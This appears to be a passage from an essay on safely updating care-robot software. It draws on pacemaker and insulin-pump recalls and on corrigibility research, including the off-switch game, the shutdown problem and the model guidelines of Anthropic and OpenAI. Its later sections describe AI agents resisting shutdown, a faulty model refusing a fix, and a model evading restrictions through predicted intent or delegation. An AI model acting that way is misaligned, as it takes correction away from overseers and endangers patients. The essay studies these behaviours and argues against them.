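Most of Regulation 156's conditions would suit a robot with little change. Suppose a care robot needs 8% of its battery to install an update, 8% to restore the old version and 2% to move into a stable posture. It should start the update only if it has at least 18% charge, plus a margin for error. It should also tell the nurse how long it will be unavailable and, afterwards, whether the update worked.

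The parked condition is harder to apply to a robot. A car can detect that it is parked from a few simple signals, such as its speed, gear and parking brake. A care robot has to check that nobody is leaning on it and that its arms carry no load, and those measurements are less certain.

Private cars are also parked for much of the day, so waiting for a safe moment rarely delays an update by more than a few hours. Many factory arms and household robots have similar pauses. A robot that supports a person or holds up a load for long periods may have no such pauses, and its manufacturer would have to create them, for example by providing a second robot or a mechanical support that can take the weight.

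A faulty new version can also do more immediate harm in a robot than in a car. A car that loses drive power can usually coast while the driver steers it towards the side of the road, but a humanoid may fall within a second. The Jeep fault caused no known injuries, but a similar reset in a robot carrying a patient could easily cause one. The robot's manufacturer therefore needs stronger evidence that an update is safe before activating it, even if the robot installs it while safely docked.

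Operating restrictions carry over well to robots when the hazard depends on something that fixed software can check. Waymo could exclude freeways because its maps show where they are. A hospital could bar a robot from a particular ward or from lifting anyone above a set weight. A ban on lifting patients in wet clothing is less reliable if the robot has to recognise the wet clothing itself, so a nurse might have to confirm that the patient is dry before each lift.

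Waymo's cars could also keep working on city streets while the freeways were off limits. A robot that only lifts patients has no other work to do if the fault affects every lift. The hospital would then need enough staff or ordinary hoists to lift patients without the robot, perhaps for weeks. If it has neither, it will be under pressure to keep using the faulty robot or to accept a fix that nobody has finished testing.

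## How medical devices are updated

A car can park before it activates an update, but a pacemaker may have to work day and night for years, so its software has to change while the patient still needs it. The danger of interrupting a device depends largely on how long the patient can manage without it. Someone whose heart barely beats by itself may faint within seconds if her pacemaker stops. Hospital staff can keep a ventilator patient breathing for a few minutes with a hand-squeezed bag, or move her to a second machine. Most people who use an insulin pump can disconnect it for half an hour, because the insulin already under their skin keeps working.

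The history of updating pacemakers and pumps is good evidence about how to keep a vital function going during an update and who should agree to the update. It helps little in predicting how a new neural network will behave, because these devices mostly run conventional software.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government advisory, describes the pacemakers' weaknesses. The devices used a key and a time stamp to check who was sending radio commands, but an attacker could get around the check and change the pacing. They also did not limit the number of "wake-up" signals they accepted, so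 an attacker could drain the battery by sending them repeatedly. An attacker had to be close to the patient and highly skilled. Researchers had demonstrated an attack in public, but its code was not publicly available.

BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reproduces the FDA's notice. The agency classed the update as a recall, although nobody had to return a device. It knew of no patients harmed by an attacker. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes to install. During installation, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that kept its life-sustaining features and paced the heart at 67 beats per minute. It then returned to the patient's own settings.

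The pacemaker's backup mode does the same job as the trusted controller in the Simplex architecture, and clinic staff stand by in case it fails. The FDA told staff to save the patient's settings before the update and to check afterwards that the pacemaker had left backup mode.

### Weighing the update against the weakness

The FDA published the failure rates that St. Jude had seen in earlier firmware updates. Multiplying them by the 465,000 affected devices in the United States gives the number of failures to expect if every patient had the update:

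| Malfunction | Published rate | Expected among 465,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old version reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Patient's settings lost | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Most of these failures are mild, since a pacemaker that reloads its old version works as it did before. The 14 complete losses are the main argument against updating everyone, because the weakness had caused no known harm.

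However, the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that they will stay rare. Update failures are roughly independent of one another, so 14 is a reasonable forecast for them. Attacks could come in a cluster if someone published working code, although attackers would have to get close to each patient, which would limit how fast the attacks spread.

Suppose the update removes the weakness completely, and a serious attack does as much harm as a complete loss of function. The break-even point is then a 0.003% chance, or about one in 33,000, of such an attack over the remaining life of a patient's pacemaker. The update is worthwhile for patients whose risk is higher. Across all 465,000 patients, the break-even risk would mean about three serious attacks a year if every device had five years left, or about 14 in a year if every device had one year left.

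A patient takes the whole risk of a pacemaker update on the day it is done, but benefits from the added protection over the following years. This helps to explain why the FDA advised doctors to consider the age of the device. A patient who is due for a new pacemaker gains little from updating the old one, especially as pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the fix.

The FDA also told doctors to consider the patient's preference and how much she depended on pacing. Dependence increases the harm from a failed update, but also from an attack, which could happen anywhere. It is therefore a better reason to choose the place of the update carefully than to skip it. The FDA suggested updating dependent patients' devices where staff could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device.

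### What doctors did with the choice

*Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (Saxon and Varma, 2020) covers these pacemakers and the implanted defibrillators for which Abbott offered a similar update in 2018. A defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 24% of active devices had the new firmware. Nine of 220,500 pacemakers and eight of 196,800 defibrillators got stuck in backup mode and needed replacing, or about one in 24,500 for each type.

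That is slightly worse than the rate of 1 in 33,000 on the FDA's list, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. The failures were less severe than a complete loss of function. A pacemaker stuck in backup mode still paces the heart, but doctors can't adjust it.

Patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have the update. The study called this justifiable because a few devices needed replacing. It also called deferral in general justifiable because nobody had reported an attack.

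Doctors disagreed about what to recommend. A cardiologist at The University of Kansas Health System did not encourage patients to have the update, judging a new pacing problem far more likely than a security breach. In American College of Cardiology's *Communication Strategies For Addressing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of CIEDs* (2018), the cardiologist David Slotwiner took the opposite view and wanted routine software updates to become the standard of care. The Kansas cardiologist may have been right for many patients in 2017, but nobody could check the estimate of attack risk behind that judgment. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, a security engineer described this as the first time doctors had really had to decide whether to fix a cyber-threat when the fix put patients at risk.

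### How waiting created a new hazard

The case for deferring an update assumes that a device left on its old software stays as safe as it was. Qian, Channels and colleagues, in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (2022), describe a 56-year-old woman for whom this was probably untrue. Her Abbott defibrillator still ran the old firmware, and a monitor in her home communicated with it by radio. Abbott had remotely updated nearly all the monitors in use.

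The monitor connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this pattern as a possible attack and put the defibrillator into backup mode, which lowered the threshold for detecting dangerous rhythms from the patient's usual 160 beats per minute to 146. She had a known rhythm disorder that could push her heart rate above 150 without requiring a shock. The defibrillator shocked her while she was sitting on her couch, and again two hours later.

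Her doctors concluded that the shocks were most likely a mistake, but they couldn't confirm it because the backup mode did not record her heart rhythm. A care robot's backup controller should therefore keep a log, even if it does little else.

Of about 83,000 defibrillators of these types that Abbott monitored remotely, roughly 250 (0.30%) had reset to backup mode this way. That is more than 70 times the rate at which the update left defibrillators needing replacement. The comparison exaggerates the danger of waiting, because doctors could reverse the reset and most resets need not lead to a shock. Still, every reported reset happened in a device without the new firmware, so counting only cyberattacks understated the risk of deferring the update.

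After the case, the clinic called in its other patients with old firmware. It updated 61 of them with no adverse reactions, which by itself rules out only failure rates above about 5%.

The problem resembles the mix-and-match attacks on update systems, except that the manufacturer created the mix of versions. A care robot could face the same problem if its charging dock or the hospital's network received new software while the robot was still delaying its own update. A manufacturer that allows a delay has to keep testing the old version with everything else it updates, and shorten the delay limit if the combination turns out to be dangerous.

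### When the backup mode is the danger

Boston Scientific's pacemakers have a backup called Safety Mode, meant to maintain pacing after a critical failure. *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025) recounts the company's 2023 disclosure that the mode may pause pacing for about 20 seconds. Three patients who depended on their pacemakers had died. A pacemaker normally withholds a pulse when it senses a natural heartbeat. If the backup detects another electrical signal as a heartbeat, it can withhold pulses the patient needs.

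In December 2024, Boston Scientific recalled some pacemakers from its newer Accolade family. A manufacturing fault could leave the battery unable to supply enough power, particularly during radio communication, and the resulting resets could trigger Safety Mode. The FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) explains that the mode was permanent, so a patient whose pacemaker entered it needed surgery to replace the device.

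The company released an update in August 2025 to prevent this outside the clinic. The new software tested the battery and turned off a wireless link if the battery was too weak to support it safely. But in some situations the link did not turn off completely. A magnet near the pacemaker could also distort the test, so some patients lost the link even though their batteries could support it safely.

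Boston Scientific still urged doctors to install the update in all Accolade pacemakers while it worked on a correction. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* quotes the company as saying that the new faults did not affect sensing or therapy. If that is right, the advice was sound, because by the delay formula, waiting for a corrected version would have left patients with the larger risk for longer.

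The correction arrived in March 2026. By then, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the overall problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The FDA does not attribute these deaths and injuries to the August update.

The March instructions called for a prompt appointment for patients who had missed the August update, had four years or less of battery life left and could be harmed by Safety Mode. Everyone else could wait for a routine check, which might be up to a year away. A robot manufacturer could similarly give a robot with a worn gripper days to install a grip fix and a new robot several weeks.

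The three histories suggest that a simple backup is useful for a short, supervised change but may be unsafe for long or unsupervised use. Abbott's backup mode supported hundreds of thousands of patients for a few minutes each in a clinic. A similar mode probably caused the shocks at home, where nobody knew it was running. A care robot's manufacturer should therefore test the backup controller as thoroughly as the main one, on patients of different sizes and conditions, and limit how long the backup may run before someone has to help.

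### Insulin pumps stop during the update

Makers of insulin pumps take a different approach and let updates interrupt insulin delivery, because a short pause is acceptable. The MiniMed 780G pump can adjust insulin doses automatically using readings from a glucose sensor. According to MiniMed's instructions, downloading an update can take up to 90 minutes, during which the pump works normally. Installation takes about 20 minutes, during which insulin delivery and glucose readings both stop.

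The user has to disconnect from the pump before installation. An earlier guide to the process (Medtronic, 2023) shows a checklist that the user acknowledges item by item before suspending delivery. The app also lets the user postpone the update to a time when she is not about to eat, drive or sleep.

After the pump restarts, automated dosing takes up to five hours to warm up, according to MiniMed's guide for health professionals. Until then, the user runs the pump in manual mode, preferably with a simpler feature that suspends insulin when her glucose is low or about to be low. A robot could also return to work in stages, for instance by carrying linen for an hour after an update before it lifts anyone.

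Tandem Diabetes Care makes a competing pump, the Mobi. The company's *Before You Begin Checklist* allows about 15 minutes without insulin for an update, and its *Tandem Mobi System* adds that users must complete online training before they can start. *How to Update*, also from Tandem, warns that losing the internet connection or closing the app partway through may leave the pump unable to function. Users therefore need another way to inject insulin, such as a syringe, at hand during the update.

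A successful update can also be dangerous if the pump loses its record of what it was doing. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Warnings and Precautions* cautions that the update resets the record of insulin still active in the body to zero. Suppose a user's high glucose calls for 4 units, and 3 units from an earlier dose are still working. The pump should suggest 1 more unit. After the update it may suggest 4, which could push her glucose dangerously low. Tandem tells users not to rely on the active insulin figure for a while after the update. A robot has the same problem if its memory isn't carried over from the old controller to the new one, but a care robot's manufacturer couldn't expect a patient to compensate for the lost memory while the robot is lifting her.

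Pumps also stop when something goes wrong. MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* describes an error in which the 780G detects an unexpected software condition, stops all insulin and sounds an alarm. Delivery stays off until the user restarts it. Stopping like this would be dangerous in a pacemaker, but it makes sense for a pump because a large overdose of insulin can be dangerous sooner than a short gap in delivery. The right backup depends on which mistake the patient can survive for longer, and when a robot is holding a patient, that is almost always holding on too long rather than letting go.

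### Changes the regulator approves in advance

A maker of medical devices may need the FDA's permission before it makes a significant change, which is inconvenient if it wants to retrain a learned model often. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

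The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other changes may still need one. The FDA guidance also recommends using the labelling to tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may alter how it performs.

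For a care robot sold as a medical device, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the grip policy on new data if the maximum force stayed the same and the new version passed a set number of test lifts with a mannequin. The plan probably would not cover using the robot to lift children. The rule on when to activate an update and the limit on delaying it would fit naturally in the part about installation, though this is an inference from the guidance, which does not focus on robots.

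These plans suit improvements the manufacturer can foresee. A safety update often fixes a fault that nobody foresaw, so the plan may not cover it. The manufacturer might then have to restrict the device's operation while it waits for permission to install a finished fix. A broadly worded plan would reduce this problem, but the FDA would then be approving changes it can't properly assess.

### Security patches

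According to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, the FDA considers patches for security weaknesses routine and does not often require additional review. This helps patches reach devices quickly, which is valuable, but they can receive less outside scrutiny than a retrained model, even though either could stop a device from working.

Section 524B, a US law in force since March 2023, requires makers of new connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after a device goes on sale. They must provide patches on a reasonable regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity*, the agency added a section on these duties to its guidance in June 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the guidance's definition of a "cyber device" expansive, so a networked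 care robot sold as a medical device would probably fall under it.

The law requires the maker to make patches available, but it doesn't require a patient to accept one. The freedom to refuse a patch is easier to defend for an implant than for equipment on a hospital's network. No attack on an implant is known to have hurt anyone, but in HealthTech (2026), Phil Englert of the security group Health-ISAC describes ransomware attacks that cut hospitals off from critical systems and affected patient safety. An unpatched robot could let an attacker into the network and endanger patients it has no contact with.

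### A patient's refusal and a machine's

A patient who declines a pacemaker update is deciding about her own body, and she bears most of the risk. Her doctor can explain the risks of both choices, and she may reasonably care more about avoiding a device failure next week than a cyberattack in five years. She can also change her mind at the next visit.

Sometimes a patient can have a device restricted instead of updated. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that doctors could turn off radio communication in defibrillators that could not accept the 2018 update. This blocks attacks by radio without changing the firmware, but it presumably also ends remote monitoring.

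Many patients without the update may never have faced a clear choice, so it would be wrong to count them all as having refused it. The woman in the case report had frequent device checks, yet nobody had completed the update. FDA advisers on patient engagement stressed in 2019 that warnings about security weaknesses should make clear when patients need to act.

The usual reasons for respecting a patient's refusal don't apply when an embodied model declines a fix for its grip. Any injury would be to someone else, who may not know that an update exists, and the model would weigh any advice using its own faulty network. The low uptake of the pacemaker update therefore doesn't justify letting a robot refuse one.

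The patient being lifted has a better claim to a say, but a hospital can't let each patient choose the software on a shared robot. It can let her decline a robot that has a known fault or runs a new, little-used version, and offer her an ordinary hoist instead. She needs that choice before the lift begins, when staff should also tell her that the robot may set her down early if its grip starts to fail, because there will be no time to ask her during the lift.

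## Whether the model itself may say no

An embodied model doesn't have a right to refuse an update the way a patient has a right to refuse treatment, but there may be other reasons to let it refuse. It may have information that the authorised updater lacks, or it may correctly judge that the update is a mistake. Whether either reason justifies a refusal depends on how reliable the model's judgment is, and on whether people can use its information and still make the decision themselves.

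### How much a faulty model's objection is worth

The fault that a safety update is meant to fix can also distort the model's assessment of the update. A network that underestimates its grip force will rate its current grip as gentle and a gentler replacement as too weak. High confidence in that assessment is no reassurance, because the same fault may cause both the error and the confidence.

Suppose that 2% of the updates that pass a manufacturer's tests are worse than the versions they replace, and that the model objects to 90% of those. If it also objects to 5% of the good updates, an objection raises the chance that the update is bad from 2% to 27%. If a fault in the model makes it object to half of the good updates, an objection raises the chance only to 3.5%. A nurse who sees one objection can't tell whether the model objects to 5% of good updates or to half of them.

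A robot that refused whenever its model objected would reject nearly three good updates for every bad one in the better case, and about 27 in the worse case. Refusing would make sense only if installing a bad update did at least that many times as much harm as missing a good one. The objection can still be useful, since in the better case it means a 27% chance that the update is bad, which is a good reason for the manufacturer to check the update again before installing it on more robots.

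### What corrigibility requires

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for a corrigible agent. As Thorstad lists them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

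A care robot that met these conditions would let the manufacturer replace its model and would report truthfully whether its arms were loaded. It would tell the staff if its update link stopped working. It would also leave enough storage free for the next update.

The conditions do not specify how a robot should carry out a stop that is itself dangerous. A robot holding a patient in the air tolerates the order if it freezes, and arguably assists with it if it lowers her onto the bed. But a robot that takes ten minutes to find the perfect place to put her could also be described as "assisting". A safer approach would be to treat the stop as a separate short task with a defined end (the patient is resting on a surface), a time limit and a controller that the manufacturer has tested for this purpose.

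The robot can make stopping safer by choosing plans that it can abort at any point. Suppose the direct route to the wheelchair has no surface within reach to set the patient on for most of the way, while a route along the bed takes 10 seconds longer but always lets the robot lower the patient within 5 seconds. Using the earlier illustrative figures for the patient lift, the extra 10 seconds add about 2 injuries per million lifts. If the grip starts to slip halfway through one lift in 10,000, being able to set the patient down prevents about 8 injuries per million. The slower route is therefore safer even if nobody ever sends a stop order, and it lets the robot obey one at almost any moment.

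### The off-switch game

Corrigibility would be easier to achieve if a robot had its own reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot would have such a reason. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

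Suppose the robot can finish a lift on the old version. Finishing is worth +10 to the patient if the grip is sound and −20 if it is failing, while setting her back on the bed is worth 0. The robot is 80% sure the grip is sound, so acting directly is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the person can tell whether the grip is sound, she allows the good lifts and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

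The robot gains 4 by waiting. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the person, the gain over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) )

which here is min(8, 4) = 4. Neither term can be negative, so a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly. The result depends on the robot treating her decision as information. If it models her stop orders as random events, like lightning strikes, it has nothing to gain from waiting for them.

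People do make mistakes, and the robot may be more confident than in this example. The table adds a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time:

| Robot's choice | 80% sure the grip is sound | 99% sure the grip is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 4 | 9.7 |
| Wait for someone who is never wrong | 8 | 9.9 |
| Wait for someone who is wrong 10% of the time | 6.8 | 8.9 |

The robot that is 80% sure should defer to anyone who is wrong less than a third of the time, but the robot that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

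This is a good argument for choosing carefully who may stop or update a robot, but a much weaker one for letting the robot decide whom to obey. The 99% in the table is the robot's own estimate, and a fault can raise it without improving the grip. A faulty robot could then correctly calculate from its own figures that it should ignore the manufacturer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. That would help, but a manufacturer can't assume that a model it is about to repair has the right level. The duty to accept an update should therefore not depend on the model's calculation.

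### When the robot feels what the updater can't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. This is false during a lift, because the robot's arms measure the patient's weight while the updater may be in another country. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when each side has private information.

Their example concerns an assistant that can run some code to delete a person's files. Only the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

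| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she allows it. Since each version is equally likely, the overall average is 1.

The assistant and the person do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is newer. She then allows newer code on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though they both want the same outcome and she makes the best choice she can with what she knows.

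The assistant does better still if it can tell the person which type of code it has. She then runs only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. So if a robot receives an update order during a lift and the updater doesn't know about the patient, the robot has a reason to report the patient's weight and let the updater decide, rather than ignore the order and decide for itself.

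The theorem assumes that the robot and the updater share the same goal and that the person is rational, so it doesn't favour either side. An updater who sent the robot everything it knew about the fault could just as well leave the decision to the robot. But an update repairs the model, so there is more reason to doubt the model's reasoning than the updater's. The robot's sensors may still work, and fixed software can report the load directly from them.

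Reporting also takes time. If a question and answer take 2 seconds, the robot keeps running the old version during that time. With the rare fault in the earlier example, that adds a risk of only 0.4 injuries per million. If the grip is already slipping, it adds 8,000 per million. The updater can avoid the delay by sending its decision rule with the update, such as "activate when both arms read zero, and set the patient down first if the grip slips". The robot then applies the updater's rule to its own measurements.

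Garber and colleagues found that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but that a limited channel can make it optimal for the machine to defer to the person less often. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can have the same effect. A robot that can send only a "busy" signal might therefore do best by deferring less, since the signal doesn't distinguish carrying a patient from carrying towels. The robot's report should include the load on each arm, the nearest safe surface and the time needed to reach it. The model covers a single decision in which asking doesn't reduce the payoff, so it can't show how a robot and an updater would behave over months of repeated delays.

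### Whether every stop calls for the same response

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad changes this definition in a way that suits robots, requiring the agent to shut down on request in specified circumstances, because the desirable response may vary with the situation. Thorstad also drops the ban on encouraging a shutdown, because an agent should perhaps encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to disaster.

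Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so applying the argument to a care robot is an inference. The inference is natural because the right response to "stop" depends on whether the robot is holding a patient or a mop.

Thornley is more pessimistic about how agents will respond to attempts to stop them. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome of continuing will reliably try to prevent a shutdown. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, the chance that someone presses it is 50%, so the average is 7. If the agent can reduce that chance to 10%, the average rises to 9.4. The agent resists only because it expects to achieve more by continuing, so it doesn't need a drive for self-preservation.

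Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog would rather eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when its owner says to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is also evidence that something is wrong. If the agent concludes from it that there is a 10% chance that continuing is worth −100, the average value of continuing falls from 10 to −1, and shutting down becomes the better choice.

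The reply works only if the agent takes the request seriously enough. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to only 1%, continuing is still worth 8.9, so the agent resists. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents "that always do what we want", and hard to train them specifically not to tamper with a shutdown button. Thorstad answers that occasionally disobeying is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may be true, but an embodied model could drop someone by misjudging a single request.

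Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a different argument for expecting resistance, based on situations an agent never met in training. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits what the agent did in training. Under that assumption, most of the possible goals can favour continuing over shutting down in a new situation. Thorstad objects that trained models generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The objection is convincing for today's large models, but they generalise imperfectly, and a model may have seen very few stop orders that arrived while it was holding someone. Thorstad accepts that including more shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

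Thornley and others have proposed training the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a remedy that does not rely on it interpreting requests correctly. The agent then tries to do well in the time it has but has no preference about how long that is, so it has no reason to resist a shutdown. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds, where an agent collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents chose short and long games almost equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

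Thorstad points out that this can greatly reduce performance. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long one yields two. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 1.5. If the long game yields 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. Both agents get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

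A care robot trained this way could have a worse problem. An agent that strictly followed the rule would have no preference between a run that ends after 25 seconds with the patient in the air and one that ends after 50 seconds with her in the wheelchair, because the two runs differ in length. This is an inference from the definition, since the experiments involved no such task. The manufacturer could avoid this by having fixed software set the patient down after every stop order, so that she would be safe whenever the model's own run ended.

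Thorstad seems right that the correct response depends on the circumstances, and Thornley's doubts are a good reason not to let the model define those circumstances. The authorised updater can list them in advance, such as "arms loaded" or "patient standing with support", and attach a response and a delay limit to each. This also reduces performance somewhat, because the robot will sometimes set a patient down unnecessarily, but much less than training it to be indifferent to whether it finishes the lift.

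### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading AI developers publish documents on how their models should respond to correction. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The version online in May 2026 gives the highest priority to being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude should not undermine a properly authorised person's order to stop an action, even if it is confident in its own reasoning.

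Anthropic places oversight above ethics in general, though Askell and Carlsmith explain that it does not consider oversight more important than being good. It sets this priority because training is imperfect. A version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. A model with a grip fault is a physical example of the same problem.

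The constitution also advises Claude to raise concerns before it begins a task, because a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. A surgeon with doubts about an operation, for example, should decline to perform it rather than stop halfway through. But even when stopping midway could do harm, Claude should not use illegitimate means, such as deception or sabotage, to prevent an authorised person from pausing it.

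A care robot could follow both the surgeon comparison and the rule about pausing, because the first concerns the model's own objections and the second concerns an order from someone else. If its model doubts that the grip is safe, the robot should say so before it lifts the patient, and it should not freeze halfway because of a doubt it could have raised earlier. If the manufacturer orders a stop during the lift, the surgeon comparison doesn't entitle the model to finish the lift, but it does give the manufacturer a good reason to define "stop" as setting the patient down.

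OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The new version has a separate principle on supporting human oversight and correction, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). GPT models must remain corrigible and cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut them down. They must also obey instructions to pause or stop work. The principle is at the "Root" level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it.

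The principle's reasoning is close to Anthropic's. A model's judgment may be wrong even when it is confident, so it does not override legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing the model. A model that disagrees should raise its concerns through legitimate channels where they exist. It must not hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring. The same rules apply to human control over future models. According to 日本時事新聞, the August version already included an instruction that models not aim at escaping shutdown, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

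A model could try to avoid the rule by predicting what people would want. For example, it might reason that the manufacturer would surely withdraw the update if it could see the patient. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rules this out. A model may point out consequences that someone has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person might eventually decide as a decision already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. The new version of the Model Spec also forbids models to get around a restriction by delegating, so a robot that the manufacturer had barred from lifting patients could not ask a second robot to do the lift.

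OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI's earlier *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions that seemed good for society, OpenAI would in effect be making moral decisions for everyone who used them.

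The Model Spec is less clear about a stop that hurts someone. It requires specific permission for side effects that would burden other people beyond what social norms accept, and dropping a patient would surely qualify. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the October version moved the principle on side effects from the Root level to the "User" level, which users can override. A model that ranked the two principles mechanically might therefore stop instantly even if that endangered the patient. A more sensible reading is that lowering the patient first is part of cooperating with the stop, unless the order explicitly forbids it. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach models what to do in difficult cases. A stop order during a lift would be a better example.

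The documents are also limited in scope. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access Claude models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The Model Spec covers GPT models in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's service for developers. A robot maker might use one of these models as a planner, but neither document was designed for a network that sets the force in a robot's arms. Both documents also describe intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

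### Three policies for the care robot

A manufacturer could train or program the care robot to accept every update immediately, to accept after a limited delay that it reports, or to refuse when its model judges that the update is wrong. The figures from the patient lift allow a rough comparison of these options, assuming that the update is good, that it arrives halfway through a lift with the rare fault, and that the robot does 20 lifts a day.

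| Policy | Expected injuries per million robots |
|---|---|
| Accept immediately, with the patient in the air | 50,000 |
| Finish the transfer, then accept | 6 |
| Refuse, and work for a year on the old version | about 65,700 |

A robot that accepts every update immediately defers fully to its updater, but it ignores what its sensors can measure. The off-switch game doesn't support this policy, because the person in that game knows what she is allowing. An updater who sends a fix to 10,000 robots at once doesn't know that one of them is holding a patient, and so hasn't decided to change its controller at that moment. Immediate acceptance is suitable when the robot is idle, or when the updater knows the robot is carrying a load and still wants the change.

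Refusal does the most harm in this example, although it looks harmless on the first day. After about nine months, its expected harm exceeds that of a mid-air switch. Refusal is better if the update is bad, and some genuine updates are, as the Jeep owners found. But a faulty model may reject many good updates for each bad one, and its own confidence is no guide to how often it does so. Refusal also prevents the manufacturer from correcting the judgment that led to it.

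A bounded delay avoids most of the harm from either refusing the update or accepting it immediately. The robot gets time to put the patient down, and the updater keeps the final decision. This policy depends on people being able to check the delay, so the robot should report that it has received the update, why it is waiting and when it will activate the update at the latest. If the model objects to the update itself, it can include its reasons in the report, but the deadline still applies unless the manufacturer pauses or withdraws the release.

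The model can also decline work. A robot that doubts its grip, whether it is running the old version or the new one, can ask a nurse to use a hoist before it lifts anyone. It can then act on its doubts without resisting correction. Someone should still review a robot that often declines, because it might be detecting a real hazard or its model might have a new fault.

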